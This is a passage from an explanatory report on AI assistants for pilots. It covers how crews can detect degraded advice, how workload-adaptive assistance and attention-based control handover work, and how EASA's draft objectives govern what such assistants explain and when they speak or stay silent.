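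On Air France 447, the computers rejected sensor readings as invalid during a real stall. On the Turkish flight to Amsterdam, they accepted a height that was wrong by about 2,000 feet. A message showing only whether data are valid therefore can't rule out either kind of mistake. The Turkish crew needed one more line, such as "autothrottle using left altimeter". An AI assistant that combines dozens of inputs would likewise need to show which advice depends on a suspect input.

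### How long it takes to learn from experience

Pilots might try to notice a decline by remembering how often the advice was wrong. Suppose a pilot starts with even odds that an assistant's error rate has risen from 5% to 30%. A wrong recommendation is six times as likely from the degraded assistant (0.30 / 0.05), so each one multiplies the odds of a decline by 6. Each right one multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74.

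Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which makes it easy to calculate an average. If the assistant has degraded, each decision adds on average

0.30 × ln(6) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.95) ≈ 0.324.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln(20), or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.324 gives about nine decisions. The exact average is closer to 12, because the odds move in jumps and usually overshoot the target.

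The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 diversion experiment had made a median of 1.5 diversions. Two diversions would be enough to reach 20 to 1 only if the advice was wrong both times, and the degraded assistant has a 9% chance of being wrong twice. It has a 49% chance of being right both times, which would give the pilot reason to trust it more than before.

Starting at even odds also assumes that the pilot is already suspicious. A pilot who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant has degraded would need about 23 decisions by the same method. The calculation counts only decisions whose outcomes the pilot learns, and a crew that lands safely at one airport rarely finds out whether another would have been better. Even a long career might not include nine such decisions.

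The calculation does not apply to a pilot who can see that a particular recommendation is wrong. Snow on the runway is a good reason to reject an airport, however often the assistant has been right. Pilots therefore do better to check each recommendation than to rely on their memory of the assistant's record.

### Remedies and their workload

The table compares five ways of catching unreliable advice. The entries for added workload are mostly estimates based on how each method works, because the experiments above did not measure it directly.

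| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cross-check | A sensor or recommendation that conflicts with other evidence | Errors that both sources share | Almost none if software compares them, several seconds or more if the pilot does |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Disagreement between pilot and assistant | Mistakes that both make | The whole effort of an unaided decision |
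| Calibrated confidence | Cases that the assistant can tell are difficult | Confident errors | A glance for each recommendation, plus time to find an alternative when confidence is low |
| Warning outside the operational design domain | Conditions that the designers did not test | Failures in ordinary conditions | One more unsolicited message, then work without the assistant |
| Fleet-wide monitoring | Rare faults that recur across many flights | The first cases, and harm that nobody records | Almost none if automatic, a few minutes for each written report |

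An automatic cross-check would have suited the Turkish flight best. While the aircraft was level, its two radio altimeters disagreed by about 2,000 feet, and software could have compared them continuously without distracting the crew. Two conflicting readings don't show which sensor is wrong, but the software could have found out by checking both against the ordinary altimeter, which measures air pressure. The crew would still have needed to know what to do about the autothrottle.

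Checks by the pilot take longer, and they may not be independent. The pilots flying to San Antonio could compare routes against a display of forecast turbulence, but this could not show them that the software should have allowed for errors in the forecasts. Checking the current weather or asking a crew ahead would have been a better test. Layton and colleagues suggest that the software could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them, but warn that pilots might then overlook a better route that the software had missed.

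The participants who sketched their own routes provide the closest evidence on deciding before seeing the system's suggestion, although they never saw a suggestion afterwards. They thought more about uncertainty on the Portland flight, but some needed as many as six attempts to find a route to San Antonio. A pilot would have time for that in cruise, but not while gliding towards a field.

Deciding first also makes every disagreement a clue that the assistant may have become unreliable, even if nobody learns the outcome. As an invented example, suppose each decision has two options, the pilot is right 90% of the time, and the pilot and the assistant make their errors independently. They disagree on 14% of decisions when the assistant is working normally and on 34% when its error rate has risen to 30%. By the same method as before, the pilot would need about 24 decisions to reach odds of 20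 to 1. That is more than the earlier figure of nine, but routine choices of route or altitude come up far more often than diversions. An airline could have its crews decide first on some quiet flights and let software count the disagreements.

A permanent confidence gauge takes up attention even when the pilot's trust is appropriate. Okamura and Yamada note in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that researchers have studied continuous displays much more than ways of detecting that someone trusts a system too much or too little, and they propose a method for detecting this. If it worked in a cockpit, the assistant could stay quiet until a pilot accepted several low-confidence recommendations in a row. The method would not help when the assistant gave wrong advice with high confidence, because the pilot would appear to be relying on the assistant correctly.

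Warnings about a system's operational design domain, the conditions its designers built and tested it for, can catch some confident errors because they don't depend on the model's confidence in its answer. The icing project found several conditions that might call for such a warning. In simulation, the neural network estimated the effects of ice very accurately, but this was largely thanks to measurements of the forces on the control surfaces, and Bragg and colleagues thought these measurements might be less accurate in practice. In flight tests, turbulence appeared to distort their measurements of how ice affected lift. They also calculated that long waves in the atmosphere, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

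An icing aid can detect turbulence and could therefore warn the pilot that its estimates are unreliable there. Waves that resemble ice are more difficult, because the aid would first have to recognise that the problem is not ice. Warnings in every patch of rough air would also become nuisance alerts. A justified warning will often come in bad weather, leaving the pilot to do the assistant's work during one of the busiest parts of the flight. The San Antonio flight would probably not have triggered a warning, since the planner was meant for routing aircraft around thunderstorms.

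Fleet-wide monitoring makes up for the shortage of experience by pooling results from many crews. If an airline's crews made three diversions a day with known outcomes, the airline would have nine results in three days. Pooling works best for finding software faults, because aircraft with identical software share them, and is less useful for finding one aircraft with a damaged sensor. Somebody also has to judge which diversions were good decisions, which is much harder than recording where the aircraft landed. EASA's draft objectives for AI systems include monitoring in service.

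The 737's altimeter faults show the risk of depending on pilots' reports. Turkish Airlines had been raising the problem with Boeing since 2001. In 2004 Boeing's safety board discussed two cases in which the autothrottle had reduced thrust too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because it expected pilots to have enough warning to intervene. Boeing was receiving about 400,000 reports of technical problems a year, about 13,000 of them on this generation of the 737, and very few concerned altimeter faults that affected the automatic flight systems.

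Flight recorders contained several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported. Two similar incidents had occurred shortly before the Amsterdam accident, but the fault did not reappear on the ground or on the return flights, so the crews did not report it. In 2008 Turkish Airlines' flight safety department received 550 reports from its crews, and none mentioned the altimeters, the false landing gear warnings or the early "RETARD".

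Software that searched the recordings for a negative height in flight would have found these cases without adding to pilots' work. That search would be easy to write because an aircraft in flight cannot be below the ground. Bad diversion advice produces no such obvious error in the data, so an airline would have to record what the assistant recommended, what data it used and what the crew chose, and then have experts review a sample of the decisions.

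## Measuring a pilot's workload to decide when to help

An AI assistant has to decide in real time when to speak to the pilot. Researchers have tried to improve these decisions by estimating the pilot's workload from moment to moment and adjusting the help to match, an approach they call adaptive assistance.

### From a signal to a response

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which the system monitors the pilot and the flight, estimates the pilot's state, and changes how it helps when the estimate crosses a threshold.

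| Signal | Typical sign of high workload | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flight phase | Take-off, approach or an emergency checklist | It takes no account of a tired pilot or a sick colleague |
| Control inputs | Larger or more frequent corrections | Turbulence causes them too, and a pilot who is thinking hard may touch nothing |
| Speech | Higher pitch, slower replies | Pilots may say nothing for minutes at a time |
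| Gaze | Wider pupils, fewer instruments scanned | Pupils also react to light, and a pilot can look at a display without taking it in |
| Heart activity | A faster, more regular beat | Fear and physical effort have similar effects |
| Brain signals | Stronger theta waves at the front of the head, weaker alpha waves further back | Electrodes also pick up eye and muscle movements |

Suppose the workload estimate is high after the engine failure over France. The assistant could delay a note about the weather in Paris until the crew has finished the checklist, or shorten its explanation for choosing Toulouse to "dry runway". It could show a message as text while a controller is talking. It could also take over a task, such as tuning the next radio frequency.

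Changing an alert's channel matters because busy people can fail to hear an alarm. Massé, Bartheye and Fabre, in *How Does Cognitive Fatigue and Mental Workload Influence Alarm Detection*, call this inattentional deafness and link it to high workload and fatigue. The right response also depends on why the workload is high. Taking over the radio helps a pilot struggling with radio calls but does little for one struggling to hold the aircraft level.

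### From the Pilot's Associate to rules for restraint

The idea is about forty years old. In February 1986 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Pilot's Associate programme to help fighter pilots cope with too much information. Its software had two parts that assessed the situation, two that made plans and one that communicated with the pilot. Michael McCoy, an engineer at McDonnell Aircraft, proposed that such systems infer the pilot's intentions, because a fighter pilot has too little time to explain them.

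The US Army then applied the idea to helicopters. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes how the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate estimated the crew's intentions, then chose display pages, removed unneeded symbols and divided tasks between the crew and the software.

A later DARPA programme on "augmented cognition" aimed to adapt help to the user's mental state. Aviation Today (2005) reported on a test in which people flew four simulated missions with support and four without. The support included releasing decoys automatically, with the pilot's approval. Interim results showed a 200% increase in targeting, but the experimenters deployed the support at random during the missions, so the test could not show whether measuring workload improves the timing of help.

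In Germany, Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte developed "cognitive assistants", which have their own model of the crew's goals and tasks. Under their rules, the assistant lets the crew work for as long as possible. If the crew is neglecting the most urgent task, the assistant draws attention to it. If the crew is too overloaded to do that task, the assistant makes the situation easier to handle. As a last resort, it takes over only tasks that the crew cannot do or that would be too risky to leave to them. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant built for military helicopter crews that chooses among such interventions based on the crew's current and expected tasks and workload.

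Under these rules, an assistant would first remind a crew that had forgotten to lower the landing gear. If the crew was too busy to respond, it might propose abandoning the approach, and it would lower the gear itself only as a last resort. High workload is therefore a reason to speak only about the most urgent task, rather than to stay silent.

### Air-Guardian: comparing two kinds of attention

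MIT's Air-Guardian does not estimate workload. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained a neural network to fly by imitating experts, then compared the pilot's gaze with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image influences the network's output. They reduce each to a single point, the weighted centre

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

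where *x*ᵢ is the position of a pixel and *w*ᵢ its weight. If the two centres are farther apart than a set threshold, the network takes control. Otherwise the pilot flies. (One printed equation has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text describes this rule throughout.)

A single centre can be misleading. If a network gave equal weight to an obstacle on the left and a target on the right, the centre would fall in the empty space between them, and a pilot looking at either would seem inattentive. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network that tends to highlight one goal, and say that other types would need a more complex comparison.

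In the simulator test, six people steered an aircraft through a canyon with a joystick while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The test used people with no training in the task because the network was no better than a professional pilot. Each person made ten flights with the guardian and ten without, and the collision rate was 23% with it and 46% without. The paper gives *p* = 0.0004 for this difference. If the flights are treated as independent, about 14 collisions in 60 flights against 28 in 60 gives a *p* nearer 0.01, so the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

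It is less clear that comparing attention caused the improvement. Collisions may have fallen simply because the network flew better than beginners. The experiment did not test this by having the network take over at random moments or fly the whole way.

In the second test, six people each flew a real drone towards a red camping chair 16 times, with the guardian on for half of the flights. With it, the average maximum distance from the straight line to the chair fell from 1.03 to 0.86 (*p* = 0.05), and the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10. Yin and colleagues take both as signs of lower risk, but they report no collision rates for the drone. They also describe replacing the pilot's gaze with the saliency map of a network that imitated a pilot, and they include further eye-tracking flights in supplementary material.

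The researchers tuned the threshold by hand to balance the pilot's control against performance. They acknowledge that the guardian cannot guarantee safety, because it does not check the pilot's control inputs while the two centres agree. An overloaded pilot who looks at the right place but makes the wrong input gets no help. The guardian could also take control from an expert who looks at a hazard that the network has not learned to recognise.

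MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* quotes a June 2026 Forbes article praising Air-Guardian as a partner that "understands when to act and when to stay silent". The published tests do not support that description, because the system took over the controls rather than giving advice it could have withheld. An earlier MIT News article reports feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, might make it clearer when the system takes control.

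A system can also use gaze to time its hints, though the evidence comes from simulated military command centres, not cockpits. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), mission commanders performed better with visual cues that responded to where they were looking, although 88% of them did not notice the cues. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) describes a system that shows a message or a blinking red box only when the commander is not already looking at the critical event. Unlike Parasuraman and Miller's impatient aid, such cues avoid telling people what they already know. However, people who don't notice the cues probably won't notice if the cues stop appearing.

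### How accurate are workload classifiers?

Most attempts to classify pilots' workload use electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results.

| Setting | What the classifier distinguished | Pilots | Accuracy | Described as tested on new pilots? |
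|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Levels of workload | Not given | 82.6% | Yes |
| Simulator | Normal state, low and high workload | 10 | 86.1% | No |
| Simulator | Fatigue, workload, distraction and normal state | 7 | 75% | No |
| Simulator | Low and high workload | 10 | 95% | No |
| Real flight | Low and high workload | Not given | 70.8% | No |
| Flight | Low, medium and high workload | 10 | 91.7% | No |

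Only the 82.6% figure clearly applies to pilots whose recordings were absent from the training data. Brain signals differ from person to person, so a classifier can do well on the pilots it was trained on and badly on others. Researchers also cut recordings into windows a few seconds long. If neighbouring windows are split between the training and test data, the classifier is tested on data very similar to its training data.

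Yuan and colleagues tested their own classifiers across 37 flight cadets, but the classifiers' task was to tell left steep turns from right ones. The cadets rated right turns slightly more demanding, but they always flew the left turn first, so a classifier could have picked up fatigue or anything else that changed with time.

Like an alarm for a rare hazard, even an accurate detector is often wrong about an uncommon state. Suppose that workload is high 10% of the time, and that an invented detector correctly identifies 86% of high-workload moments and 86% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the share of its high-workload verdicts that are right is

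(0.86 × 0.10) / (0.86 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.90) ≈ 0.41.

On a three-hour flight, the crew would have 18 minutes of high workload. The detector would correctly identify about 15 of them, but it would also label about 23 of the 162 calmer minutes as high workload. An assistant that went silent whenever the detector indicated high workload would be silent for about 38 minutes, most of them needlessly, and would still interrupt during two or three busy minutes. Delaying minor messages does little harm, but delaying news that the destination is closing could leave the crew with fewer options.

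The assistant should therefore use the 41% probability of high workload instead of treating the verdict as certain. Suppose the earlier suggestion of a better diversion airport has a benefit of 10, and a needless message does harm of 1 at low workload and 20 at high workload. After a high-workload verdict, the average harm is about 8.7. Under the utility rule, the assistant should then speak if the probability that the suggestion is useful exceeds 0.47. If it treated the verdict as certain, the threshold would be 0.67.

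Taking flight phase into account makes the detector much more useful. If workload is high 60% of the time on approach and 2% of the time in the cruise, 90% of the detector's high-workload readings are correct on approach, but only 11% are in the cruise. Aircraft systems already track flight phase without sensors on the pilot, so designers should find out how much the electrodes add before asking crews to wear them.

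### Explanations when people are busy

An assistant that speaks at the right moment still has to decide how much to explain. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance* (Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2025), 30 people controlled simulated drones while doing several tasks at once. An AI system helped with one task and gave basic explanations of what it had perceived. The researchers set the workload at one of three levels and gave the AI-assisted task either high or low priority.

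At higher workload, people did worse on the assisted task and relied more on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, even though many were false. Workload did not significantly change how much they used the explanations, but priority did. Pilots may therefore not read an explanation available on request when they consider the matter minor, even if they have time.

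Alami and colleagues see some of the extra reliance as sensible because it freed attention for other work. The drop in verification is more worrying, since checking matters most when alerts are often false. In a 2024 dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, Alami found that training reduced blind reliance and proposed adapting explanations to both workload and task priority.

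Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, looked more closely at when people accept bad advice. They analysed data from 34 non-pilots, who had six seconds to identify the object in a noisy picture. Participants then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 80% of the time, and in half the trials a heat map marked the parts of the picture that had influenced it. The researchers used EEG recorded during the first, unaided decision to sort each person's decisions into low and high workload.

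At high workload, the odds that people resisted wrong advice were about a tenth of those at low workload (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). They were no better at accepting right advice when workload was high. On easy decisions, people using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but on difficult ones they did worse than the AI alone. The heat maps had no significant effect at either level. Zhang and colleagues point out that the area a heat map marks often looks sensible even when the AI's answer is wrong.

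Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, which normally reduces overreliance. This seems to help little when people have no confidence in their first answer. But "high workload" in this study meant that a picture was hard to recognise. A pilot who is busy with a failed engine may still know that a runway is too short, so the result applies best to decisions that are themselves difficult.

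These findings complicate the plan to shorten explanations when workload rises, because a busy pilot has less time to read but is also more likely to follow bad advice. A shorter message should still include whatever would help the pilot spot an error, such as the age of the weather report.

### Four pilots and a checklist that kept moving

An assistant's strongest response is to take over a task, but this can also create work. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, 2026) built an assistant that carries out an engine shutdown checklist after the second pilot is incapacitated. Four pilots tried it in a simulator at Cranfield University: two military pilots, one commercial and test pilot, and one private pilot. They averaged about 5,500 flight hours.

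In each scenario, the oil in one engine overheated during the cruise. The assistant showed a countdown, usually of 5 to 10 seconds, before each action so that the pilot could stop the action. Some versions also announced the actions aloud or moved the throttle lever. Two pilots flew six scenarios and two flew eight, some starting in the seat and others returning to the cockpit after the assistant had acted.

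The pilots liked the idea of having less to do, but found that they had to watch the assistant instead. One said he could no longer act as the pilot flying because he was reading the checklist and following the computer. He also had to finish the steps it left undone: "I'm picking up half a drill now because half a drill is done." Another noticed that the assistant had not set maximum continuous thrust on the good engine before shutting down the other, so the aircraft began to lose height before anyone had arranged a descent with air traffic control.

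The pilots had helped estimate the timings, but they found them too short in the simulator. Longer countdowns might not help. One pilot said that a delay draws attention "to the expense of almost everything else". Several disliked the spoken commentary, which could mask radio calls. They suggested chimes, a way to silence the voice and a button to start the assistant once they were ready.

Saunders and colleagues based their conclusions on interviews with only four people. Their prototype was simple, and the overheating engine was not urgent enough to justify the assistant's pace. The assistant did not measure workload and followed fixed timings, so the study cannot show how adaptive help would perform. But a system that had detected the pilot's descent and radio call might have paused the checklist.

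### Help that changes without warning

An assistant that adapts to workload can be harder to predict. A pilot can learn what an assistant does if it behaves the same way on every approach, but one that reacts to heartbeats and brain waves may speak one day and stay silent the next in what looks like the same situation. Silence could already mean that all is well or that a sensor has failed, and now it may also mean that the assistant has classed the crew as busy. Help can also switch on and off repeatedly, because workload falls when the assistant takes a task and rises again when it hands the task back.

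One option is to let the pilot approve each change. Vogl and colleagues tested this with 24 Army aviators doing four simulated cockpit tasks at once. They thought it was not yet technically feasible to base decisions about help on noisy bodily signals, so their system estimated workload from a model of the 192 possible task combinations. In some sessions the system took over a task by itself, and in others it only suggested doing so. Some sessions also included a display of the system's state and reasons.

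The aviators understood the situation better when they controlled the handover (*p* < 0.001). They also looked less at tasks the system was handling, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But it could equally mean less careful monitoring, and the aviators' own ratings of trust did not change significantly. The fuller display increased workload (*p* = 0.002), mainly when the aviators also had to decide whether to accept help. The researchers recommend that the system help only with the pilot's consent and use a sparse display, with explanations on demand. However, the simulation was simple and handovers were frequent, so reading the reasons may well have taken more effort than it was worth. The study is therefore weaker evidence against explaining a rare and consequential decision.

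A system can instead show the crew its workload estimate and let them decide how to respond. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues built a Crew Workload Manager that displays each pilot's workload over the past five minutes (*Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, 2017). If one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low, it shows a message such as "Workload imbalance L". Pilots may be reluctant to admit that they are overloaded, and a display can show the problem without one pilot having to criticise the other.

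With the display, crews spent less time with unbalanced workload and did no worse on their tasks. Only six people took part, one of whom had a pilot's licence, and each worked with a partner who was secretly a member of the research team. The display showed the workload level that the researchers had set. If it had relied on the hypothetical detector above, most of the "high" readings would have been wrong.

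In a simulator study with 19 commercial pilots for the DARWIN project (DLR, 2025), a "teaming display" showed which tasks were pending and whether the pilot or the software should do each one. It could assign tasks automatically, for example according to the pilot's current performance, but the pilot could change the assignment.

The simplest way to keep help predictable is for the assistant to adapt to things the pilot can also see. The A380 already suppresses certain messages in fixed phases of flight, and crews can learn which ones. An assistant could use body signals only to delay minor messages, and show a small "messages held" marker while it does so. These signals would never affect a warning. Vogl and colleagues note that a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot consent to anything, so an assistant designed for that emergency needs a rule for acting without approval.

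## European requirements for what an assistant explains and when it speaks

An assistant that holds back messages or takes over tasks needs rules that a manufacturer can design to and a regulator can check. EASA has been working towards such rules since 2021. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper's numbered objectives, which are not yet binding, cover what an AI system should explain, how it should report its own problems and when it should keep quiet. Objectives on explanation have the prefix EXP, and those on human factors (how people work with equipment) have the prefix HF.

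### Six levels of authority

EASA classifies an AI system by who makes the decisions and who carries them out.

| Level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The pilot does both, with better information | Improved visual detection of other aircraft |
| 1B, assistance | The pilot does both, with help in choosing | Suggesting the best diversion or route |
| 2A, cooperation | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks, and the pilot can override it | Setting up the aircraft for landing |
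| 2B, collaboration | Pilot and system share a goal and can reassign tasks during the flight | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
| 3A, advanced automation | The system does both, and a person can step in if necessary | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system does both, with no human user | A fully autonomous flight |

The diversion planners from NASA and fortiss would be Level 1B. The Cranfield prototype, which carried out a checklist after a countdown, would probably be Level 2A if it used machine learning.

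The level determines which objectives apply. For Level 1A, EASA relies on existing design rules such as CS 25.1302, which requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to design cockpits that limit crew errors. The EXP objectives on explanations to users start at Level 1B, and EASA wrote most of the HF objectives, including those on speech, for Level 2. But a system's authority is a poor guide to how distracting it is. Under these rules, a diversion assistant that only gives advice could talk over a controller without breaching the objective on staying silent, although CS 25.1302 would still apply to it.

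EASA also limits how safety-critical an AI system can be. Aviation software has an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first exclude levels A and B for systems that learn from labelled examples, and will accept only level D for those that learn from unlabelled data. The maker of a diversion assistant would have to show that a wrong recommendation is not too dangerous, and might argue partly that the crew would notice the error. Experiments on overreliance provide evidence about whether crews notice such errors.

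### How much the assistant should explain

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for a system's ability to give its user "understandable, reliable and relevant information" on how it reached a result, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and accident investigators need a much more technical account, which EASA covers separately.

Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the user can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six things it might contain: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the facts it picked out this time, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For instance, if two pilots have weather information from different sources, each needs to know which source the other is using. The bare percentage in NASA's experiments would probably fail EXP-12 because it gave pilots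 nothing to check.

EXP-13 covers explanation depth, which EASA calls the "level of abstraction". The manufacturer should set the depth according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. EASA recommends concise explanations when time is short and allows more detailed ones when workload is low. Novices may need more detail than experts.

These factors can conflict. When an engine fails, a new first officer needs more detail because of inexperience but less because of the emergency. EASA calls for a trade-off between detail and mental effort but does not rank the factors.

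Trust is the most doubtful of the four. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while people who distrust it may ask for more. That is a fair description of how people behave, but designing for it would be risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews catch 60% of wrong recommendations when they see the age of the data and 20% when they don't. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of flights, leaving out the age of the data raises the share of flights with an uncaught error from 2% to 4%. If the assistant has degraded and is wrong on 30% of flights, the share rises from 12% to 24%. A crew that had come to trust the assistant over months of good advice would still be getting the shorter explanation after it degraded, when the missing detail would help them catch more errors.

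Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the depth of explanations, but only "where a customisation capability is available", so a manufacturer can comply by not offering one. EASA describes three ways to set the depth. The designer can choose a default, the user can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits fixed during design. EXP-14 doesn't specify whose setting applies when two pilots share a display. An airline could solve this by setting a minimum, such as the main reason and the age of the data, and letting each crew add to it.

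Under EXP-15, the manufacturer must decide when an explanation is available, given the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the flight. Under EXP-16, the user should be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. However, in DLR's tests of its advisory system, several pilots forgot that they could open the explanations.

### One diversion, from training to debriefing

EASA's guidance on timing covers both what users learn before a flight and what they see during it. The table applies this guidance to the example of the engine failure over western France, with a Level 1B assistant. The details are invented.

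| When | What the crew learns | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier, in training | The assistant compares weather, runways and fuel but has no data on traffic at other airports. If it reports low confidence, check the weather with a controller. | EXP-15, EXP-18 |
| Before choosing an airport | "Toulouse: dry runway, 900 metres to spare. Weather 10 minutes old." | EXP-12, EXP-13, EXP-15 |
| While comparing airports, on request | "Bordeaux: 8 minutes closer, but wet, with 200 metres to spare." | EXP-16 |
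| On the way to Toulouse | "Crosswind increasing. Above 30 knots, Bordeaux becomes first choice." | EXP-15 |
| If the weather data stop arriving | "No new weather since 14:10. Ranking may be out of date." | EXP-19 |
| After landing | The full calculation, the data behind it and the airports it rejected | EXP-16 |

The line about Toulouse has 11 words and takes just under three seconds to read at ordinary speed. It gives the crew two facts they can check: the state of the runway and the age of the report.

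EASA calls what users learn in advance "latent explainability", because they can draw on it later to interpret what the system does. It could include changes the airline has made, such as having the assistant favour airports where the airline employs mechanics. A crew that did not know this could mistake a commercial preference for a judgement about safety.

EASA wants systems that act by themselves to inform the crew before taking any action that affects the flight. Its example is a system that can lower the landing gear, where the crew should know beforehand because the gear adds drag and because advance notice avoids startling them. The system can provide information about longer-term plans while carrying them out.

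EASA goes too far when it adds that a user in a time-critical situation would get no benefit from a real-time explanation. This is reasonable for a terrain warning, where the pilot should climb before asking why. But a crew with a failed engine may have 20 minutes before landing and only two or three to choose an airport. EXP-12 is meant to let the crew judge the recommendation, and they could not do so if the assistant postponed the whole explanation.

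### Reporting its own failures

EXP-17 requires the manufacturer to ensure that each explanation is valid. The objective is a single sentence with no suggested way of complying, even though a convincing but false explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

Engineers could test an explanation's validity by changing the condition it cites. Suppose the assistant ranks Toulouse above Bordeaux and gives Bordeaux's wet runway as the reason. Engineers could run the same case with a dry runway at Bordeaux. If Bordeaux rises in the ranking, the explanation is at least partly right. If nothing changes, the wet runway was probably not the deciding factor.

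EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover unreliable advice. EASA expects an AI system to monitor whether it is inside its operational design domain and the level of confidence in its output. Under EXP-18, users' training and instructions should include procedures for what to do with the results of this monitoring. Under EXP-19, users should be told of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Pairing the warning with a procedure is sensible, since the Turkish Airlines crew noticed their faulty altimeter but had no procedure for responding to it. The objectives cannot guarantee a warning, because a system may report high confidence in a wrong output even in ordinary conditions, as the research on icing aids suggests.

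For Level 2, HF-06 adds that during complex abnormal situations the system should be able to detect whether it has stopped working, is working but giving inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. It should then explain the cause and what the crew would lose by switching it off. Unreliable information is the most practical of these to detect, because software can compare sensors and check the age of data. Inappropriate output is much harder for a system to detect, because one that could do so reliably would usually have given a better answer.

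EASA allows for this with what it calls safety risk mitigation. A separate monitor can check the AI's output, shut the AI off and hand over to a conventional backup. In a diversion assistant, ordinary software could calculate the landing distance and block any runway that was too short, even if the neural network had ranked it first. EASA also suggests letting users switch an AI function off so that wrong outputs do not distract them.

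A decline in performance can be too slow for any one crew to notice, so detecting it takes recordings from many flights. EXP-09 requires the manufacturer to provide these recordings. EASA suggests that they start automatically and contain enough data to detect deviations, reconstruct the inputs and outputs that led to each one, and follow trends over long periods. For investigations, an airborne system should also store data in memory that can survive a crash.

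### Staying silent and speaking up

Two of the Level 2 objectives appear to contradict each other. Under HF-14, a system that speaks natural language should not interfere with the user's other communications or activities. It should take turns, leave room for other people and keep "silent when needed". Under HF-07, it should detect poor decisions in time-critical situations, alert the user and help.

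In the same engine failure, but with a Level 2B assistant, the two pilots are discussing Bordeaux, which is closer, and are about to choose it. The assistant has calculated that the aircraft would have almost no distance to spare on Bordeaux's wet runway. Under HF-14, the assistant should let the pilots finish, but under HF-07 it should object while they can still change their minds.

Under an EASA exception, the assistant might interrupt background conversation with a higher-priority message if "a priority message or emergency situation is not being addressed". This clearly covers a crew discussing the weather in Paris while an engine is on fire. It fits the Bordeaux case badly because the pilots are addressing the emergency, though perhaps with the wrong answer. The assistant could interrupt them only if its objection counted as a priority message, a term EASA does not define. The exception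 is also only part of a suggested way to comply, so it permits an interruption without requiring it.

Switching channels resolves some of the conflict, because HF-14 applies to speech and HF-24 says the system should be able to switch to text or vibration when people are busy listening. Suppose that in 90 seconds the aircraft will pass the last sensible point for turning towards Toulouse, and the crew needs 40 seconds to understand a spoken objection, agree and turn. The assistant can show "Bordeaux: 50 metres to spare" at once and wait up to 50 seconds for a pause. If the crew still hasn't responded, the assistant should speak. The text alone might be enough, since Latorella's pilots took about 38 seconds to start acting on a text instruction that arrived while they were listening to something else.

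That solution works if the assistant correctly identifies a poor decision. EASA acknowledges that a decision can be judged only by the decision-maker's goals and available information, and that crews can often correct an imperfect decision with later ones. But the assistant may lack information that the crew has. In the Hamburg scenario, the software had no data on traffic, so under HF-07 it might have objected when pilots sensibly avoided Hanover.

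As with alarms for rare hazards, most objections could be unjustified. If crews make poor choices in 2% of emergencies, and the assistant objects to 90% of those and 10% of good choices, only about 16% of its objections will be right. EASA suggests that stress in the pilot's voice could help reveal a hurried decision, but a pilot can also sound stressed while making a good one. Most objections should therefore be phrased as a fact or a question, such as "Have you allowed for the wet runway?", which a pilot with a good answer can dismiss quickly.

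Message priority is decided in two stages. During design, the manufacturer decides which kinds of message can interrupt, and EASA decides whether to approve the system. In flight, the software has to determine whether the current message qualifies and whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. The in-flight decision is much less predictable because it depends on how well the software interprets conversation in a noisy cockpit.

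Designers rank conventional alerts by urgency in advance. Talking assistants would be safer with a similar short list of messages that can interrupt conversation, such as warnings about an unsafe runway or forgotten landing gear. The list needs a limit because a manufacturer is more likely to be criticized for one missing warning than for a hundred unnecessary ones, and so has a reason to rank too many messages as urgent.

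Under HF-21, pilots should also be able to turn off spoken language and use other channels instead. EASA considers simply muting a degraded system "neither sufficient nor acceptable", because the information must still reach the crew. The same reasoning applies to terrain alarms, which some pilots mute altogether.

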